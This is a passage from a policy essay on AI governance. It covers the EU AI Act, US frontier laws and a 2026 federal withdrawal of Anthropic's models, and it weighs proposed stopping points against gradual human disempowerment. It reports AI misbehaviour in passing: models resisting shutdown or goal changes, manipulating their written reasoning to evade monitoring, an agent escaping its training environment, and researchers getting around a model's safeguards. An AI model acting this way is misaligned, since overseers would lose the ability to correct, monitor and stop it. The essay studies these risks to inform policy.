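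Article 27 of the Act sets out the European assessment of people's rights. The bank and the benefits office must each describe who will be affected, what harm could follow and how people will oversee the system. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the duty applies to the first use of a system, and an organisation can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases. The organisation must send the results to the authority that supervises it. The hospital doesn't have to do an assessment, because Article 27 covers uses listed in Annex III and the hospital's scan reader counts as high-risk on different grounds, as a medical device.

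The date a system goes into use also matters. If all three systems had gone into use in November 2027, none would have had to meet the high-risk rules at first. The benefits office and the public hospital would have had until August 2030 to comply. The bank would not have had to comply unless its system's design changed significantly.

Neither the EU nor Britain requires any public body to assess the three changes together. In Britain, the data protection regulator comes closest, because all three organisations handle personal data. But its task is to protect that data, so if each organisation handled its records properly, it would have no reason to object, even if the country lost thousands of people who knew how to make these decisions.

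The EU has more of the necessary information. If an equality body needs documents about any of the systems for its work, it can obtain them from the authorities that supervise that system. The Commission's AI Office might also have some of the information. If a single developer had built all three systems on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise that developer's work for the bank and the benefits office. It would not supervise the hospital's system, because medical devices are an exception, and national authorities would still supervise the three organisations that used the systems.

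The EU could do more with fairly small changes. The AI Office has to write a standard questionnaire for Article 27 assessments and could include a question about how many staff would still be able to decide cases without the system. The Commission could publish the combined answers with its annual review of the lists. Hospitals would need a similar question outside this questionnaire. The totals would be crude, but no official statistic now records how many staff could still do this work without AI.

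### Loss of control in the Act and the code

The Act and its code of practice both address human control, but mostly over individual AI systems. Article 14 concerns the people who oversee one system, and its stated aim is to prevent harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's introduction also endorses "human agency and oversight," meaning that AI should serve people as a tool, respect their autonomy and remain under appropriate human control. The Act's ban on manipulation protects an individual's ability to make an informed choice.

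The code goes further and names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that its signatories must always assess. The other three are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. This risk is close to the sudden AI takeover that Kulveit and colleagues contrast with gradual disempowerment.

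A model could pass all these tests and still contribute to gradual disempowerment. In the example, the bank, the hospital and the benefits office could each switch off an obedient system, but might no longer have staff who could do its work. The Digital Omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, inaccuracy, weak security and lack of transparency as the risks that justify the high-risk rules. Better AI would reduce most of these risks, but would also give organisations more reason to delegate work to it.

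Under the code, developers should consider wider risks to society, including risks to democratic processes and from concentrated power, which is the closest it comes to addressing gradual disempowerment. But the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so no developer would have to assess the combined effect if thousands of organisations handed over decisions to many ordinary models.

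Burnham's proposal has a similar emphasis. He wants elected governments to shape the future of AI, which is a broader aim than keeping a model obedient. But the first guardrail is that AI should do what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. None of the other three guardrails would require a government to find out how much it could still do without AI.

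## American AI law, from small state statutes to sudden federal action

Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written most of the rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Three states have done this in small steps since 2025. The federal government had promised to leave the industry alone, but in June 2026 it took a much larger step than any state by forcing one developer to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release.

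### A vetoed bill that came back in parts

California first tried a more comprehensive law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down promptly. The protocol had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, so each company would have set its own.

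The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack causing mass casualties or $500 million of damage. It would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, created a Board of Frontier Models, and given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

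Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or worked in a high-risk setting. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI was developing. In the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks.

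His objection to the size test would have grown stronger with time. The bill raised its dollar thresholds each year with inflation. That adjustment would protect the federal minimum wage, but it would have weakened this law if computing became cheaper. Suppose a training run cost $150 million in 2024 and the price of computing halved by 2027. The same run would cost $75 million, while the threshold would have risen to perhaps $106 million, so a developer could train the same model without being covered by the law. A state agency could have changed the number of operations in the definition, but not the $100 million threshold. The largest developers would probably have stayed above the threshold, because they spend more on each generation of models.

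After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and the legislature based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. He signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), describes its approach as light-touch. Developers must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a standard their answers have to meet. New York and Illinois then passed laws of their own:

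| Law | In effect from | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

California sets reporting deadlines, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue over $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first fine is therefore at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. Illinois was the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier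 AI* (2026).

This is layering across states. By 2028 the three states will have restored the vetoed bill's published protocols, 72-hour reports and yearly audits, though the audits will start two years later than California's legislature wanted. But California still lacks the two parts that could have stopped a model, the compulsory shutdown capability and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The shutdown requirement may return. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes an expert report for Newsom whose proposals would require developers to prove that their shutdown capability works and let the state order a shutdown. Small steps restored the disclosure duties fairly quickly, probably because these burden developers the least.

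### What the state laws would detect

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The AI model also had to show a dangerous capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading its developer's control. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 people and required the harm to come from a single incident.

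These definitions suit sudden disasters. Suppose 5,000 employers let AI systems choose whom to interview, and each employer's system costs applicants a total of $300,000 in pay by wrongly rejecting them. The losses add up to $1.5 billion, but no developer would have to report them, because no single incident caused them and no model attacked anything or escaped. The bank, hospital and benefits office in the previous section would have nothing to report either, because the duties fall on companies that develop models, not on organisations that use them.

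Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored critical decisions therefore applies to SB 53, the law he signed. It also selects developers by the computing power they use, which is a very poor measure of how many decisions their customers have handed over to AI.

The law comes closest to detecting such a transfer inside the AI companies. The 2025 draft required developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model might get around oversight. AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies. If the assessments also recorded how much of that code people could still check or write themselves, regulators would have an early measure of delegation at companies that already delegate an unusual amount of work to AI.

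### Nineteen days without Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials. In May the White House drafted an order that would have given the government access to such models for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received them. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. This bargaining resembles the kind Lindblom described.

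President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and it was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers take part in its framework voluntarily. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. The order specifies that nothing in the framework authorises a compulsory licence, and it leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

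On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government sent the company a letter under export control law, ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government called the order unprecedented in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

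The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

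OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners from 26 June. Officials cleared a broad release by 8 July.

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal affairs site Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by his think tank, the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that developers who saw what happened to Anthropic will treat a request as an order. He worries that a president could secretly favour a political ally or a company in which his family has invested. Conner's think tank is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion by 26 June.

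The government thus gained power over AI through small steps, without a vote in Congress. Scholars of policy drift would call part of this "conversion", because officials used controls meant to keep technology from foreigners to take a product away from Americans too. An analysis in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any licensing scheme that lacked a plausible basis in statute. But courts act only when someone sues, and both companies chose to cooperate.

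Two companies in four weeks are a small sample. The government finished its framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. Kornbluh describes the same testing regime as voluntary and too weak. She and Conner may both be right, since a government can have the power to stop a model without being good at judging when to use that power. By Kornbluh's figures, the federal AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

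The episode shows that a government can take an advanced model away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. By Collingridge's reasoning, this was also the easiest time to do it, because Fable 5 was three days old and Anthropic's older models still worked. The letter concerned one security problem, and officials never had to choose openly how far AI development should go, so this was not a decision point.

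### Long calm and sudden bursts

In 1993 the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a theory that might explain both the slow years and the hurried fortnight. They called it punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from palaeontologists who thought species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, Robinson presents the theory as a way to reconcile Lindblom with critics such as Schulman.

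Most of the time, officials, committees and interest groups who specialise in an issue handle it among themselves and resist large changes. Then an event draws in people outside this group. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, public attention brought press coverage and political interest, which kept the public's attention on nuclear power. Baumgartner and Jones called this positive feedback.

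The best evidence comes from federal budgets. With James True, they found that very small and very large changes were more common than standard theories predicted, and moderate changes were rarer. An invented example shows how different this is from ordinary variation. Suppose a programme's budget changes by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in nine years out of ten and 20 points in the tenth. Its overall standard deviation is 6.6 points. The table compares it with a programme whose changes have the same overall spread but follow a bell curve:

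| Size of the change in a year, up or down | Bell curve | Calm with bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 points | 24% | 62% |
| 5 to 15 points | 43% | 5% |
| More than 20 points | 0.2% | 3% |

An official who assumed a bell curve would expect a change of more than 20 points about once in 400 years, but it would happen about once in 32 years.

Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen later found the pattern was stronger in budgets than in news coverage or elections. They attributed this to institutional friction. Passing a law requires agreement from many more people than publishing a headline does, so pressure can build for years before anything changes. Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, objects that the theory describes the pattern of change without explaining its causes, and would put more emphasis on policy entrepreneurs, the people who work to get a change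 adopted.

The federal events of June fit the theory loosely. A policy of leaving companies alone gave way within weeks of Mythos, but no statute changed and most of the earlier situation returned in July. The state laws fit less well because they are a series of moderate steps, which should be rare under the theory. The record also covers only two years, compared with decades for the budget figures.

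The public alarm of September 2026 is a better example of positive feedback. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Other prominent figures had been giving similar estimates for years, so new information can't explain much of the panic.

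Policy moved more slowly. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators. By the end of November Kornbluh could list several federal bills and plans, but Congress had not passed any. Institutional friction could explain this delay, but so could a Congress that never intended to act. Later events will test the theory better. It would gain support if Congress did nothing for years and then passed a sweeping law, and lose some if Congress passed a modest disclosure law in 2027.

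A gradual loss of human influence may never produce an alarming event like Three Mile Island. The dangers Axios lists are mostly sudden, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that resist shutdown. A law written in the alarm over one of these would probably concentrate on sudden dangers. People who want to limit gradual delegation to AI would need proposals ready to add when Congress took up AI legislation.

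### Amodei's case for binding rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that governments could no longer rely on the small steps he had once supported. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 he thought AI might become very dangerous but didn't know in what form. A detailed law might have burdened companies and still missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore backed measures that preserved options or gave governments better information, such as transparency laws, chip export controls and collecting data on jobs.

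Amodei now calls these measures "not enough". He thinks Mythos removed any doubt that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security, and that biological risks may follow soon. He wants the government to regulate frontier models as it does aircraft, with mandatory tests and audits and the power to block or reverse a release. He thinks legislators move so slowly that even their recent actions are at least a year behind the technology.

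Amodei waited for evidence and then changed his mind, which is what incrementalists hope for. But the evidence was about hacking, which researchers can test before a release. The comparison with aircraft also shows that his proposal, like the EU's code, would miss a growing dependence on safe models. An aviation regulator checks whether a plane is safe to fly, and has no reason to ask whether a town could manage without flights after its railway closed. Amodei discusses jobs, taxes and the balance of power between state and society, but as separate policy areas.

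He also has a large commercial interest. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A rich company with many safety researchers could meet strict rules more easily than a new competitor. Predictable rules would also reduce the risk of another sudden shutdown, which Bove thinks could hinder the share sale. Yet Amodei's proposal would let the government block Anthropic's products, and the company's 12 June statement accepted that power in principle while asking for a fair, transparent process set by statute. His interest is a good reason for legislators to check what the tests would cost smaller developers.

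### Kornbluh's deadlines

Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, wants Congress to give companies and presidents less discretion. She would write developers' duties into statute, make companies prove to independent testers that their models meet safety standards, and create an expert agency with its own source of funding. The Supreme Court has allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, so she would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules.

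Her most useful idea for preventing policy drift is a default rule that takes effect if the agency misses a deadline. She cites hazardous waste as a precedent. In 1984 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency until 8 May 1990 to finish setting treatment standards for the wastes it regulated. If it failed, companies could no longer dispose of the remaining wastes on land. The agency issued the last standards on the day they were due.

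Under such a rule, delay harms the industry, which gives it a reason to want the agency to finish. SB 1047 had a much weaker default. If the state had not updated its definition of a covered model by 2027, the old definition would have stayed in effect, however outdated.

Automatic defaults can't speed up Congress, which has to pass the statute first. Legislators would also have to write the fallback rule early, with the kind of poor information that made Amodei cautious in 2023. A simple fallback would reduce this problem. For instance, Congress could require a human official to investigate and decide every benefit claim if an agency had not set standards for automated decisions within two years. That would directly address the slow transfer of decisions to AI, while most of the proposals Kornbluh lists concern dangerous models, shutdown switches and incident reports.

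### The case for caution and state experiments

AEI, a free-market think tank, opposes federal licensing for reasons close to Lindblom's. It argues that industry standards should come from people who use the technology and learn from the results. This process is slower and messier than licensing, but easier to adapt and less likely to protect established companies from newcomers.

The Fable episode gives this argument some support. According to Anthropic, the government withdrew a model over a technique that exposed nothing uniquely dangerous, and the remedy made the model less useful for ordinary programming. If this was a mistake, it took less than three weeks to correct. But learning from results is harder when the results arrive late. The California committee's analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report on this problem, which is essentially the Collingridge dilemma.

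State laws might provide evidence about a policy without committing the whole country to it. By 2029, Congress could find out whether the first Illinois audits had uncovered problems that developers' published frameworks had left out. It would be harder to learn whether the laws made anyone safer. Economists can compare jobs on either side of a state border when one state raises its minimum wage, but the same few AI companies sell the same models in every state. If New York's reporting rule led them to build safer models, people in Texas would benefit too, and researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison.

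States could run much better experiments on how public offices use AI. One state could keep human caseworkers in charge of benefit claims while a neighbouring state automated the decisions. After five years, researchers could compare errors, waiting times and the number of staff who could still decide a claim without the software. Such differences between states may not last, because in December 2025 Trump signed an order that sought to supersede state AI laws his administration considered restrictive, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. By contrast, a bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would set national minimum standards and leave states free to go further.

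## Proposals for a point at which governments must decide

Since June 2026, politicians and AI companies have proposed firmer stopping points for AI. Neither the American state laws nor the brief withdrawal of Anthropic's models that month required a government to decide how far AI should go. To work, a stopping point needs a trigger, someone to measure whether it has been reached, someone with the power to act, and a consequence. Most of the proposals leave at least one of these unspecified.

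### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most drastic American proposal is a bill that would ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, unveiled it on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government.

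Development of advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level department was running and had set rules for reviewing models. The department would then monitor frontier systems, have dangerous capabilities removed and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty.

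The bill therefore says what the trigger is, who measures it and what the penalty is. The trigger is difficult to place because it covers "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence, so that governments have early warning. Common Dreams reports that the ban would cover programs that can subvert shutdown commands. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the forbidden traits. If so, the trigger would be met on the day the law took effect, and Congress would be voting on whether to withdraw existing products. Legislators might want to do that, but they should understand before voting that the bill would have this effect.

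The pause has no end date, so delay by the new department would hurt the industry rather than the public. This arrangement resembles the default rules Kornbluh recommends. It also gives opponents of AI a reason to keep the department from finishing its work, just as opponents of a higher minimum wage only have to keep Congress from voting.

### Krueger's case for an international ban

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, wants an international ban. His case follows from the paper. If neither better alignment research nor restraint by one country can prevent disempowerment, countries' remaining option is to stop together.

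Krueger argues that stopping AI would be easier than regulating it. If governments allow powerful AI, regulators have to judge each model and watch how thousands of organisations use it. Inspectors enforcing a ban mainly have to find the computing power. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide.

The main difficulty is reaching such an agreement, because every major government would have to give up something it considers vital to its economy and military based on an argument that nobody has yet been able to test. Inspections would also get harder if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

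### Perplexity, with an example

OpenAI's proposal is milder and more technical. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a test text has four tokens, and a model gave the ones that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. To find the perplexity, multiply these together, take the fourth root because there are four tokens, and turn the result upside down:

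perplexity = 1 ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/4)^(1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI measures its models on a collection of its own source code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). That is a perplexity of about 2.7, roughly equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once models reach about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026), though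 he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. Perplexity at that point would be about 2.

A big advantage of the measure over a list of forbidden abilities is that nobody has to predict the next dangerous ability. Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since competitors can now see more clearly where it stands.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence can be relative to people and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control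 of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. It also explains why the first limit should depend on monitoring. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write down as they work, but models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and at solving problems without writing any.

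### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The loss comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, and loss doesn't register the improvement. Kaplan's figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report:

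| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no sacrifice. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity if the test contains a Z, so it would appear far from the limit however capable it was. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

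Some distortions occur even when no one cheats. Suppose two models each give a word a 1 in 16 chance. If one encodes the word as a single token, its loss per token is 2.77. If the other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its loss per token is 1.39. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. One fix is to measure loss per character on a shared text.

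Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

A perplexity limit might make a year's worth of AI progress take about 23 months. This estimate is based on *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, in which Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and run. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best open models overall. Ivanov isn't sure the same ratio would hold for the leading companies, particularly once they had only reinforcement learning left to improve.

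Larsen and colleagues would still accept the limit, though they worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods and save them up, so that progress would jump when the limit was lifted. They think a flawed standard could be amended, and that having one would make it easier to add others. This is Letzler's strategic incrementalism, and it carries the same danger that everyone will treat the first step as enough.

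### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had its own trigger for more than two years. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic itself would measure the danger, decide whether the safeguards were adequate and carry out the pause.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that the science of testing was less clear than it had expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments,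 it added, had been slow to act. The new policy replaced the promise with regular public reports on risk and a much narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic was both leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, since Anthropic faces the same problem as the delivery company that keeps human drivers and loses its customers. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would lose a company a lot of money. Anthropic would have borne those losses, and it was free to rewrite its promise as they grew.

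Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a draft of the new policy. He told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm. His concern about a company's own rules is very close to the argument about gradual disempowerment.

Companies sometimes stop without having promised to. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was being trained. But everyone can agree on the day an escape happened, which is harder with a gradual drift toward disempowerment.

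Several company leaders say they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said so in January, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office for a related bill. In February, the month Anthropic dropped its promise, Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed as well. Conditional offers like these can leave everyone waiting. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem with a ratification threshold, which meant nobody had to go first. An AI agreement could similarly take effect only once it covered developers that control most of the world's computing power, and none of them could then rewrite it alone.

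### When the models stop improving

The proposals compare like this:

| Proposal | Trigger | Who measures | Who acts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Human-level or precursor abilities | A new federal department | The department and the courts | Removal or destruction of the system, and penalties |
| Krueger's ban | The agreement takes effect | Inspectors, probably by tracking chips | Governments together | Development stops |
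| OpenAI's limits | A level of perplexity and other measures, not yet set | Not settled | Developers | They wait until monitoring improves |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise | Danger exceeds safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic | Training pauses |

All the proposals except Krueger's depend on what a model can do, but the disempowerment argument doesn't require models to get any better. If every developer stopped building new models tomorrow, the bank, the hospital and the benefits office could still install today's models next year, and ten thousand other organisations could follow over the next two decades, without any model crossing a threshold. Sanders and Casar also define disempowerment as something an AI system plans and carries out, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account nobody plans it.

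Limits on capability would still help. Better models can replace more people, so slower progress gives institutions more time to adjust and leaves some work that only people can do. Krueger's ban might go further if it covered making chips as well as training models, because existing models need chips to run and the supply of chips would shrink as old ones wore out. But a government that wanted a trigger for the gradual loss would have to base it on people rather than on the capability of models.

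A government would also have to set the trigger in advance. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, lectured at Harvard during a rush to repair serious software flaws that AI had found. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects one urgent matter to follow another, with much of AI policy made during them. If he is right, governments would keep postponing their response to a loss of human power that never became urgent.

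### Drawing a line on a slope

One thing a government can measure is whether an office could still do its job without AI. Suppose a benefits agency once had 1,000 people who could decide a claim unaided, and would need 300 of them to keep up an emergency service. It automates, and its trained staff leave or forget. Suppose also that it takes a year to collect the figures and three more to pass a rule and train new people. If the government waits until only 300 are left, it will be four years too late. The trigger has to be higher:

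trigger = 300 ÷ (1 − yearly loss)⁴

| Trained staff lost each year | Trigger | Time until the agency reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 353 people | 25 years |
| 8% | 419 people | 10 years |
| 20% | 732 people | 17 months |

These numbers are invented, but they show how to set a threshold in a gradual decline without choosing it arbitrarily. The threshold depends on what the agency must still be able to do, how fast it is losing that ability and how long the government takes to react. If the losses are fast, the threshold has to be set at a point where nearly three-quarters of the trained staff remain and the system still appears to be succeeding.

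The number is still somewhat arbitrary, because 300 could as well have been 280 or 320. Legislatures routinely accept this. A fixed voting age of 18 is easy to check and hard to dispute, even though nobody becomes an adult overnight. A vaguer standard, such as "meaningful human control", would invite a new argument every year, which the agency would probably win.

The agency would also be tempted merely to keep 300 names on a list. A drill would be harder to fake. For one week a year, the agency could switch off the software and decide claims by hand, while outside auditors planted errors to see whether the staff caught them.

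To extend this from one agency to the whole state, a law could list 20 essential services, such as courts, tax collection and the power grid. If five of them failed their drills in the same year, parliament would have 90 days to vote on whether to continue automating, limit it or reverse it. If it didn't vote, the services could not automate any further. Counting failures again avoids the need for weights. Parliament might well vote to continue, which would be legitimate, because the trigger is meant only to make it decide.

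Another approach requires no measurement. Since 1689, Britain's distrust of permanent armies has led it to make Parliament keep renewing the law that governs military discipline, now with a new Act at least every five years. The right to automate essential services could lapse on a similar schedule unless renewed. But Parliament always renews the law and few people notice, which shows that a regular decision can become a formality, especially when refusing has become unthinkable.

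Drills and renewals would protect the ability to take work back from AI, which is only part of human influence. Caseworkers who decide claims for one week a year have little bargaining power the rest of the year. A trigger based on how much the state still needs its people would come closer to addressing what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but nobody knows how to measure that need, and a state could meet the requirement by giving people pointless work.

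### The case that ordinary policy is enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of these proposals address the wrong problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they don't consider superintelligence a useful basis for policy.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is about the gap between inventing something and using it. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors and trained workers and managers to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar rebuilding, and adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a hospital tool for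 predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but in use missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. They also discuss a survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI. The survey estimated that this use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

They expect people to stay in charge because control can take many forms, including audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access and ways to shut it off. As AI does more of the work, more jobs will consist of specifying and supervising it. Companies have reasons to keep control because customers and regulators punish those that don't. In their example, the self-driving car company Cruise collapsed after an accident, while its more careful rival Waymo flourished.

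Narayanan and Kapoor object that drastic limits concentrate power. If only a few approved companies or agencies may have the strongest AI, they gain enormous influence. Competition suffers, and a single failure or leak can affect the whole society, which has had no practice in defending itself. As training gets cheaper, the authorities must also watch more and more people to enforce the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm from any source, and would build it through measures such as stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They also favour policies that reduce uncertainty, because experts disagree too much about the risks to settle on sweeping measures.

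### How slow is adoption?

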